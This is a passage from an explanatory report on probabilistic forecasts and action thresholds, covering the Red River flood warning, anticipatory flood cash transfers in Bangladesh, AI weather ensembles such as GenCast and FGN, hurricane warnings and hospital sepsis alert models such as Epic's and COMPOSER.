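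Local officials also contributed to the failure. According to the National Research Council, they wanted a single number that the science could not justify, and by relying on it they in effect handed responsibility for the city's risk to the weather service. Pielke thought that local authorities should decide how to fight the flood, and that forecasters should not determine how much risk a community takes. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, faults both officials and forecasters for planning around what they thought most likely and thinking too little about the worst case. Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, separates responsibility for using a forecast from the question of how well the forecasters made and explained it. East Grand Forks's mayor, Lynn Stauss, saw it differently. "We relied on that prediction," Stauss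 told the Associated Press ten years later in *Lessons from the flood*, adding that residents would have prepared better if the forecasters had stressed their uncertainty.

The officials did allow for error in the 49-foot forecast. They added 3 feet and prepared for 52, much as one might set an alert threshold below the damage threshold. But they did not have the forecast's spread, so they could not tell how much protection the extra 3 feet gave. With a typical error of 4.5 feet, the city had a three in four chance of staying dry. A council asked to accept a one in four chance of losing the city might have chosen differently, for instance by giving up some low-lying streets to protect the rest, as Fargo did upstream.

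People did heed one warning that gave no numbers. At a press conference in March, a weather service official promised "more water than you've ever seen before", and purchases of flood insurance rose sharply afterwards. That was enough information for a homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance, but not for a city deciding how high to build its flood defenses.

### Forecasts with odds attached

The weather service's review recommended that forecasters estimate the chance of the river exceeding various levels, and probabilistic outlooks followed. Forecasters now run the river model with the weather of many past years to produce a range of crests. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that the March 2009 outlook for Fargo gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet. The river reached a record 40.8 feet, which the outlook had given about a 5% chance.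 MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013) describes how the high water surprised the area and set off an intense effort to save it.

One flood cannot show that those odds were wrong, but a city that knows the odds is still unprotected if it plans for the middle of the range. The odds may also be wrong because the range omits some sources of error. The 2013 outlook for the same area did not properly account for dry soil and empty marshes, and a model with that fault will overestimate the flood whichever past year's weather it uses.

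The change also came more slowly to the short-range forecasts that emergency managers use day to day. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reported that these forecasts still gave single water levels for the next four days. They could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, and this bias grew with lead time.

### Do people decide better when they know the odds?

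Experiments can test the forecasters' fear that the public would mishandle uncertainty. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked volunteers to play the manager of a road maintenance company. For each simulated night, the volunteers saw a forecast low temperature and decided whether to pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if ice formed. Under the cost-loss rule, they should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 17%. Some volunteers saw only the temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing or got advice on whether to salt.

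Over three experiments, the volunteers who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall. They salted more often when they should have and less often when they didn't need to, and they trusted the forecast more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, volunteers who were given only a temperature became reluctant to act on them. Those who were given the odds were less affected, presumably because they had been told to expect some misses.

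This is direct evidence against the fear that stating uncertainty destroys trust. However, it comes from a game with small stakes, in which players made the same choice many times and saw the result each time. The officials in Grand Forks had only one chance to decide, and the last comparable flood had been 18 years earlier.

Researchers on earthquake alerts have no good figure for the harm done by false alarms, but a follow-up to the road-salting study offers some evidence. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the same task and varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. People followed the advice less when it had been unnecessary more often. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the chance of freezing improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. In the formula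 for an alert's critical probability, the effect of adding that chance would mean a smaller T, the trust lost with each false alarm.

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested how changing a forecast affects trust, which bears on the forecasters' reluctance to change the 49-foot outlook. Volunteers used successive snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close schools. They lost some trust in forecasts that changed from one day to the next, but lost more in forecasts that turned out wrong. A forecaster who keeps a number for the sake of consistency is therefore probably risking more trust than they preserve.

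In *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that most people can use probabilities to make better decisions, though the way a forecaster presents them matters. They favor giving numbers alongside words, because readers differ in how probable they think "likely" means.

People misread probabilities, sometimes in ways a forecaster would not expect. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in five cities what that phrase meant. New York was the only city where a majority gave the standard answer, that it will rain on about three in ten days with such a forecast. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and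 the Impact of Visualizations*, found that some people shown a diagram of the likely range for one temperature mistook the ends of the range for the day's high and low. The readers of the Red River outlook made a similar mistake when they treated two scenarios as a minimum and a maximum. A forecast therefore needs to name the event it refers to, such as "a one in four chance that water will come over the levees".

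### A probability that sets off a payment

Emergency aid usually arrives after a disaster, once agencies have counted the damage and appealed for money. By then, households have often sold their animals or borrowed at high interest. In Bangladesh, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund tried paying before a flood peaked on the Jamuna, the local name for the lower Brahmaputra. The fund, the aid agencies and the government's forecasters agreed in advance which forecast would trigger the aid, who would receive it and what each agency would do.

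The trigger had two stages. The first used the Global Flood Awareness System, a European service that runs a river model with an ensemble of weather forecasts. If it gave a probability above 50% of a flood of a size expected once in five years, about ten days ahead, the agencies would prepare lists, supplies and payments. The second stage used Bangladesh's own forecast of the water level about five days ahead. If that level was above the official danger level by a set margin, the agencies would act. The scheme was therefore less probabilistic than its reputation suggests, because the final decision depended on a forecast water level, much like the one for Grand Forks.

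The river met the first condition on 4 July 2020 and the second on 11 July. The fund provided about $5.2 million to three UN agencies. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to each of about 23,000 households by mobile phone, and the other two agencies provided supplies such as animal feed and hygiene kits.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) used surveys to compare households that had received the cash payments with similar households that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better than the other households, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less costly debt.

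The recipients were not chosen at random, so some of the difference may reflect who was easiest to reach with a mobile payment. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers for Climate Resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in northeast Nigeria that tested this more directly by randomly assigning households to receive money before or after a flood. Those paid before the flood took more steps to prepare.

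### Agreeing in advance to be wrong some of the time

If a fund's managers don't decide in advance what a forecast would justify, they have to argue about it while the river rises. Officials are then tempted to wait, because they can expect blame for spending millions on a flood that never comes, but can point to the forecast's uncertainty if they delay. A rule fixed in advance removes that temptation. Before anyone's reputation depends on the result, its designers can also test the trigger on past forecasts to see how often it would have released money, how often no flood would have followed, and how many floods it would have missed.

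Aid workers call a payment with no flood "acting in vain", and the schemes allow for some of it from the start. When a calibrated forecast puts the chance of a flood just above 50%, no such flood follows almost half the time. The two stages limit the waste because agencies make the cheap preparations at the longer lead time, when the forecast is less certain, and can still stop before the expensive part.

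The right threshold depends on the type of help. Suppose a payment costs 100 to deliver, and is worth 150 to a poor family in a flood and 80 in an ordinary week. Paying is worthwhile once the probability of a flood passes (100 − 80)/(150 − 80), or 29%. If sandbags cost the same and were worth the same in a flood, but were worth nothing otherwise, the threshold would be 67%. By this reasoning, a cash scheme could act well below 50%. The argument for a higher threshold is that the fund is limited, and money paid out in early July for a flood that doesn't come may not be available for a real one in August.

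A fixed rule also responds only to what its designers thought to measure. When disastrous floods struck Sylhet, in northeastern Bangladesh, in June 2022, a trigger tied to the Jamuna could not help the people there. Adding more rivers requires forecasts that are reliable where there are few gauges, and machine learning has helped with that. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds*, found that Google's AI model predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the Global Flood Awareness System identified them on the day. An agency that switches to such a model would need to retest its old threshold on past years, unless both models are calibrated for the river in question.

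## AI weather models that forecast many outcomes instead of one

The first stage of the Bangladesh flood trigger could respond to a 50% chance of flooding because a weather center had run its model many times. The probability of an event is the share of forecasts that predict it, so if 12 of 50 forecasts put more than 100 mm of rain on a valley, the probability is 24%. Price and Willson (2024) note in *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions* that producing such a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, with a physics-based model takes hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors. AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, can make a forecast in minutes on a single chip, but the first ones made only one forecast at a time, and it was a poor guide to extremes.

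### Why the first AI forecasts were too smooth

Developers trained the early models to minimize the squared error of a single forecast, which favors the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass on either side of a port, bringing winds of either 40 or 10 meters per second. A forecast of 40 or 10 has an average squared error of 450. A forecast of 25 has an average squared error of 225, so training favors it, although the wind will not be 25. If winds above 33 endanger the port's cranes, a forecast of 25 gives no indication of the one in two chance of danger.

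In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have often mistaken this smoothing for an inability to predict extremes. Several studies compared early AI models with one high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and found that the AI models underestimated record heat. But a single physics-based run describes one possible state of the atmosphere, so it can reach extremes that an average cannot. Although this makes the comparison unfair to the AI models, their smoothed forecasts will still seldom set off a point trigger with a high threshold.

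Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, avoids the averaging. It refines random noise in steps into a plausible picture of the weather 12 hours later, then repeats the process until the forecast reaches 15 days. Different noise produces a different forecast, and a GenCast ensemble contains 50 or more of them. Price and Willson report that GenCast was more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble in 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons for 2019.

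*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, FGN, which calculates the next six hours of weather in one pass, without the repeated refinement. Each network takes 32 random numbers as input. The same 32 numbers affect the calculation everywhere on the globe, which helps keep the weather in one place consistent with the weather nearby. Four separately trained networks each produce a quarter of the ensemble. Differences between the networks represent ignorance about the right model, and the random numbers represent chance.

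In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each quantity. Once the true value y is known, the penalty is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part grows with the forecasts' distance from the true value, and the second part reduces the penalty when the two forecasts differ. In the port example, a network that always forecasts 25 incurs a penalty of 15. A network that picks 10 or 40 at random incurs 7.5 on average, so training now favors forecasts of winds that could occur. This penalty is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for predictive distributions where lower is better.

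WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to make a new set of 64 forecasts every hour. A network learns how widely to spread its forecasts from the weather it trained on, where its errors are smaller than they will be on new weather, and this can make it overconfident. To counter this, Rasp and colleagues switch off random parts of the network. During training, every forecast in a set has the same parts switched off, so the network does not learn to rely on this variation for its spread. In use, each forecast has different parts switched off, which widens the spread of the set.

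### Putting a value on a forecast

Relative economic value measures how much loss a forecast would prevent for a user who follows the cost-loss rule, which a good CRPS does not show. Richardson used it to score ECMWF's rain forecasts on a scale from 0 (knowing only how often the event happens) to 1 (a perfect forecast).

Suppose a poultry farmer can pay 1 for extra cooling on any day, or lose 10 in dead birds if the day is unusually hot and the cooling is off. Over 1,000 days, a single forecast gives these results:

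| | Unusually hot | Not unusually hot |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of unusual heat | 50 hits | 40 false alarms |
| No such forecast | 50 misses | 860 correct |

Without a forecast, the farmer loses 1,000, either by cooling every day or by never cooling. With perfect forecasts, the cost would be 100. Acting on this forecast costs 90 for cooling and 500 for the missed days, or 590 in total, so

relative economic value = (1,000 − 590) / (1,000 − 100) = 0.46.

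The same table shows which farmers the forecast can help. Unusual heat occurs on 50 of the 910 days with no forecast of heat, or 5.5%, so a farmer with a cost-loss ratio below 0.055 should run the cooling on those days too. When heat is forecast, it occurs on 50 of 90 days, or 56%, and a farmer with a ratio above 0.56 should leave the cooling off even then. The forecast can change decisions only for farmers whose ratios fall between those two values. An ensemble can separate days with a 1% chance of heat from days with a 10% chance, so it is useful to more farmers.

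### One forecaster before and after

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, compared one forecast with many by turning Aardvark Weather, an existing single-forecast model, into an ensemble. Aardvark works directly from raw observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. One network turns these into a map of the current atmosphere, a second moves the map forward a day at a time, and a third converts it into forecasts for individual stations.

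Almeida and colleagues added random noise to the first network to represent uncertainty about the current weather. In the second network, they switched off a random 5% of the units at each step to represent uncertainty about how the weather would develop. They made seven versions of the starting map and ran each forward seven times, which gave 49 forecasts. They trained the ensemble further on CRPS, then tested it against the original model on how well each predicted extreme values in 2018, meaning those in roughly the top or bottom tenth for the place. They treated the original model's single forecast as a probability of 0 or 1.

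The paper's summary of the first day's results gives the single forecast positive value for cost-loss ratios of about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios of 0.01 to 0.89, without naming the variable. The same ranges appear in the paper's results for temperature at weather stations, where the first is for unusual heat and the second for unusual cold. The difference is smaller in a like-for-like comparison, but still large.

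| Temperature at weather stations | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios served at day 1, unusual heat | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Ratios served at day 1, unusual cold | 0.05 to 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Peak value at day 1 | 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Peak value at day 10 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.27 |

The ensemble helps most when users stand to lose 20 to 100 times the cost of protection (cost-loss ratios of 0.01 to 0.05). The single forecast had no value for these users. Averaged over six weather variables on a global grid, the peak value at day 10 was 0.07 for the single forecast and 0.32 for the ensemble. The gain was much smaller for strong winds at weather stations, where the peak value at day 1 was 0.23 for the single forecast and 0.34 for the ensemble. By day 7, neither had any value for these winds.

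The average of the 49 forecasts was also 11% more accurate than the original model's forecast, over all variables and lead times on the grid. Almeida and colleagues compared their ensemble with the original model as published, not with a single-forecast version given the same extra training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from that training.

Better accuracy does not fully explain the improvement either. For station temperatures one day ahead, the ensemble's average was no more accurate than the original forecast, yet the ensemble raised the peak value from 0.47 to about 0.7. In West Africa, the two were about equally accurate for temperature at most lead times, but the ensemble raised the peak value for unusual heat a day ahead from 0.06 to 0.37.

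The ensemble's spread closely matched its typical error, but its forecasts were less accurate than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with a CRPS 71% higher at day 1 and 9% to 17% higher at day 10. Its spread also reacted little to missing data. When Almeida and colleagues withheld the most influential satellite instrument, the variance due to the starting map rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, but this was such a small part of the total variance that the total changed by no more than 4%. If the forecasts got worse without the instrument, as one would expect, the ensemble would have become overconfident. A safety system that relies on such probabilities would need a separate check that its usual data are arriving.

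### Could past errors do the same job?

A forecaster could also turn the single forecast into a distribution using a record of its past errors. Almeida and colleagues didn't test this, but an idealised calculation suggests that it would close much of the gap.

Suppose the best single forecast of the temperature ten days ahead has a correlation of 0.4 with the actual temperature. If temperatures are measured in standard deviations from normal, the hottest tenth of days are those above 1.28. The forecast is an average of many possibilities, so it varies much less than the actual temperature, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. It therefore exceeds 1.28 less than once in 1,000 days, and a user who waits for it to do so before acting gets almost no value from it.

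Past errors would have a standard deviation of 0.92. With that spread, the chance of unusual heat reaches 10% once the forecast is 0.11 above normal. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acts at that level will act on 39% of days, including 68% of the hot ones, which gives a value of 0.32. This equals the ensemble's value at day 10, partly by coincidence, since the correlation of 0.4 is an assumption. The rise from almost nothing to 0.32 comes entirely from applying a suitable threshold to the same forecast.

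An ensemble should do better when the uncertainty changes from day to day or has an unusual shape. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows that ECMWF's forecasts for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 split into separate groups of tracks. A bell curve centered on the average track could put the highest probability between the groups, where few of the forecasts went.

Intense rain raises a similar problem. *MW-Nowcast* replays a storm near Beijing in July 2025, part of an episode of extreme rain that killed 30 people. The model's single forecast lost all skill for rain of 64 mm an hour within about three hours, while the ensemble kept some skill for about five. By the sixth hour, the single forecast showed only a faint patch of rain, but the ensemble's members still showed intense cores in various places. A record of the single forecast's past errors might not distinguish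 that patch from ordinary light rain. However, the ensemble had only four members, so counting how many forecast intense rain could not give a probability between 0 and 25%.

### Heat beyond the record

Past errors are least informative about unprecedented events. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. They compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (Google's operational version of FGN) with ECMWF's ensemble, both before and after they corrected it using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

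The second column of results uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In the last column, a value of 1 means records were as frequent as the probabilities implied.

| | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, 3 days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
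|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 39% to 45% | n/a | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9% to 16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11% to 21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9% to 17% | 24% | 0.97 |

For about two in five records, a user who estimated the probability beforehand by counting members of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble would have got zero. One example was in London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature exceeded all of the ensemble's forecasts from 36 and 12 hours earlier.

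The correction removed most of these misses, which supports using past errors, but it made records seem almost 40% more likely than they were. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the correction's bell curve put too much probability on extreme heat. They also cite two 2026 studies which found that, after statistical correction, single AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than single physics-based forecasts did. So a smoothed forecast can still be useful for a trigger if its users correct it first, although the correction is least certain for the rarest events.

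The AI models' advantage depended on which weather data Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. One standard reconstruction of 2022 contained 795,818 cases of record heat and another 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The results in the table use the first. Against the second, the AI models lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble did better on some measures. The AI models beat it again when forecasts were compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, but 50% to 52% of record temperatures were still hotter than every member, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF. Each forecast covers a grid square nearly 30 km across, and a single station can get hotter than the square around it. A town with a heat alarm would therefore need to adjust the forecast to its own thermometer before relying on the share of members that predict heat above the alarm's threshold. The study covers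 one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented rain or cyclones as well.

### Why a better score may not mean better decisions

Raeth and Ludwig, whose study first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, compared two ensembles in a frost test and found that the better one depended on how hardy the crop was. They found the same kind of reversal in a test of heat protection. Their conventional and machine-learning ensembles had similar overall scores for daytime temperature, but when protection was needed only at high temperatures, choosing the machine-learning ensemble cut costs by up to 9% for forecasts ten days ahead. The machine-learning ensemble also did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

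The third test was about how much wind power a supplier should promise, which depends on the whole range of wind speeds. The two ensembles differed little, though one day ahead the machine-learning ensemble had slightly lower costs despite a slightly worse CRPS.

Raeth and Ludwig explain the mismatch by noting that every standard score implies a set of costs. CRPS adds up errors at all thresholds, which suits only a user who cares about all of them. Raeth and Ludwig propose checking whether users' expected costs match their actual ones, but this check can also mislead. In long-range wind forecasts with heavy penalties for delivering less power than promised, the cheapest choice was often to promise none. Because that choice has a fixed cost, any forecast that led to it predicted the cost perfectly, even if it contained no useful information about the wind.

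*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with its AI model, and finds that in some southern European cities the better model depends on the cost of protection. The physics-based model, which detects more of the events, is better when protection is cheap relative to the loss, while the AI model, which raises fewer false alarms, is better when protection costs more. An agency choosing a model for an automatic trigger should therefore test the candidates on its own past cases, with its own costs and threshold, even if one has the best published scores.

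### A thousand possible hurricanes

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already work with an AI ensemble. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN trained on global weather and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. According to Google DeepMind, it helped the Center predict in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

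The model made 50 forecasts of each storm in 2025 and makes 1,000 in 2026. As in Richardson's study of ensemble size, the larger number matters most for rare events and users with low cost-loss ratios. If a city has a 2% chance of a direct hit by a major hurricane, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 forecasts will include one, but about 20 of 1,000 forecasts should. A forecaster can use such an ensemble to map the chance that the storm's center will pass through each area at a given time. Alet and colleagues found that FGN's maps had more economic value than GenCast's, particularly at low cost-loss ratios and several days ahead.

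Adding members to an ensemble does not correct an error they all share. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN placed storms better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds up to several days ahead. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe this as a persistent problem in AI weather models. Training may be one cause. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that a model trained further on long sequences of forecasts tracked storms well but made them far too weak. Without the long sequences, the model predicted intensity about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model and kept most of the improvement in tracks.

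A modest bias in wind speed can greatly change the probability of exceeding a threshold. Suppose a storm's peak wind at a port is forecast to be about 30 meters per second, with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of exceeding 33, roughly the threshold for a hurricane, is 23%. If every ensemble member's winds are 10% too weak, the ensemble gives 5%, and a port that secures its cranes only when the chance exceeds 10% (a cost-loss ratio of 0.1) leaves them unsecured. Running 1,000 members would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias. WeatherNext Cyclones may avoid much of this problem because it learns from observed storm winds, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues examined storms in FGN's general weather maps.

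### What the public warning shows

Most people see only a small part of this information. Even in Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, a bold line marks the average of the model's forecasts. Staff at the National Hurricane Center prepare its official forecast from many models and draw a cone around the predicted track. The Center has long based the cone's width on its forecast errors over the previous five years, so that a storm's center should stay inside the cone about two thirds of the time. Storms in the same ocean basin and season therefore get the same width, whether the ensemble's tracks agree or scatter. The cone also doesn't show how far the wind and flooding will extend.

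The Center also publishes probabilities, including the chance of hurricane-force winds at particular places. It has traditionally calculated them from 1,000 simulated storms, which it creates by varying the official forecast according to past errors, with some allowance for disagreement among models. The Center is therefore already using the alternative that Almeida and colleagues did not test, a best estimate combined with past error statistics.

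A hurricane warning means that the Center expects hurricane-force winds somewhere in the area. The definition gives no percentage, so forecasters must judge how likely the winds have to be before they "expect" them. The Center normally issues the warning 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are due, because preparations become dangerous once those winds arrive.

State and local officials, not the Center, decide on evacuations. Some of the Center's products for them have a probability built in. One map gives an "earliest reasonable" arrival time for tropical-storm-force winds, with no more than a one in ten chance that they will come sooner. The Center's surge maps show flood depths that have about a one in ten chance of being exceeded. An official who aims to finish an evacuation by the earliest reasonable time is therefore acting on a probability, even if the local plan doesn't include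 one. The official still decides whether to order the evacuation by judging the roads, the hospitals and the residents' ability to leave.

If the Center used the spread of an AI ensemble instead of past errors, its maps could show more uncertainty for less predictable storms. But the Center would first have to check the ensemble's wind speeds, because an ensemble that underestimated them would also make the earliest reasonable arrival time too late.

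## Sepsis alarms: a fixed score against a model that can say it does not know

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection. Hospital staff have hours to act, far more time than in an earthquake and far less than in a river flood. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite estimates of nearly 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but early sepsis is hard to recognise because a fast pulse or a slight fever can have many other causes.

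Many hospitals use software that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout the stay and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a set value. The score is a probability, or a number that rises and falls with one, so the alarm is a kind of probability trigger even where staff think of it as a fixed score. How well it works depends on whether the score is calibrated and on how the software handles patients unlike those it learned from.

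Calibration is harder to check for sepsis than for rain. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers usually count a case when a patient's organs begin to fail around the time doctors order antibiotics and tests for infection. If doctors never suspect the infection, the case isn't counted. A score can also look accurate partly because it predicts what doctors will order.

### When to check and when to treat

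Medicine has its own form of the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has it and does harm H to one who doesn't, for instance through the side effects of antibiotics. Treating is better on average when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, that is, when

p > H/(B + H).

If the benefit of treatment (B) is 19 times the harm (H), doctors should treat at any probability above 5%. This is the cost-loss rule with H as the cost of acting and B + H as the loss. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* cites British guidance that recommended statins for people with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease. The rule would give this 10% threshold if the benefit were nine times the harm.

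Doctors can often run a test before deciding. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when they should in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Suppose a test detects 80% of sepsis cases and gives a false positive in 10% of other patients. On a scale where needless treatment does a harm of 1 and necessary treatment a benefit of 19, the test itself costs 0.05. Compared with doing nothing, the average gains are

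- from testing, then treating if positive: 0.8 × 19p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05
- from treating at once: 19p − (1 − p)

Testing is better than doing nothing once p passes about 1%, and treating at once is better than testing once p passes about 18%.

A sepsis alarm normally prompts a nurse to check the patient, not to start antibiotics, so its alert threshold should be close to the 1% figure. But checks take up nurses' time. If that burden were set at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the threshold would rise to about 4%.

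### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after its revision

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

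With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the software flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed 1,709. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The software also gave doctors little new information, because only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

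Epic's sepsis model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63. This is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, and guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported a much better figure, and in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a suspicion of sepsis that a doctor had already acted on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

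Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it beat the old version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. The table shows the new version's results when the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases.

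| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught 60% of cases, as did a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The difference alone does not prove that the scores were miscalibrated, because the threshold that catches 60% of cases also depends on how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without. By Pauker and Kassirer's reasoning, each hospital should use calibrated scores, set its own threshold at the probability of sepsis that makes a check worthwhile, and accept whatever share of cases that catches.

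The last two rows of the table make the same software look very different. In the third row, an alert on the first day counts as correct even if the patient develops sepsis a week later. The software calculates a score every 15 minutes, and the fourth row counts every score above the threshold. The 12-hour figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to hurry to the bedside, while the whole-stay figure suits a ward that keeps a list of patients to watch.

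For the new version, Epic also recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour until the results of a complete blood count arrive, because these early scores vary too much. In Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases had already met the definition by then, so the software had no reliable score for them before the sepsis began.

### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network with a more general check of this kind. The researchers trained it at the University of California San Diego and tested it there and at Emory, using data from 515,720 patients in all. Every hour, COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from 40 items in their record, such as heart rate, white blood cell count and age.

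The network gives old measurements less weight. It multiplies each reading by

2[1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²d/24))],

where d is the number of hours since staff took the reading and α is a setting that the network learns for each type of measurement. A new reading has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old reading has a weight of 0.54. This allows for the age of a reading without letting the network learn from how often staff take readings, which depends on a hospital's routines and on how worried the doctors already are.

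Before calculating a risk, COMPOSER uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with a stored set of past cases. COMPOSER has two sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The network condenses each case into a short list of numbers, and the software measures how alike the lists are. A case that has little in common with the others in a set gets a high strangeness score. The software then calculates, for each set,

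p-value = number of stored cases at least as strange as the new one / number of stored cases.

A low p-value means that almost every stored case is more typical than the new patient. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. The table shows how this would work for three invented patients, with 100 cases in each set.

| | Sepsis cases at least as strange | Other cases at least as strange | p-values | Result |
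|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30 | 2 | 0.30 and 0.02 | Calculate the risk |
| Patient B | 12 | 60 | 0.12 and 0.60 | Calculate the risk |
| Patient C | 3 | 2 | 0.03 and 0.02 | Indeterminate |

The check only determines whether the network goes on to estimate a risk, so Patient A's resemblance to the sepsis cases doesn't set off an alarm.

Conformal prediction more often produces a list of every answer with a p-value above 0.05. For patient A the list would be "sepsis", for patient B it would be "sepsis or no sepsis", and for patient C it would be empty. If new patients come from the same population as the stored cases, the list contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. This rate is an average over many patients, and it can be much lower for a particular kind of patient.

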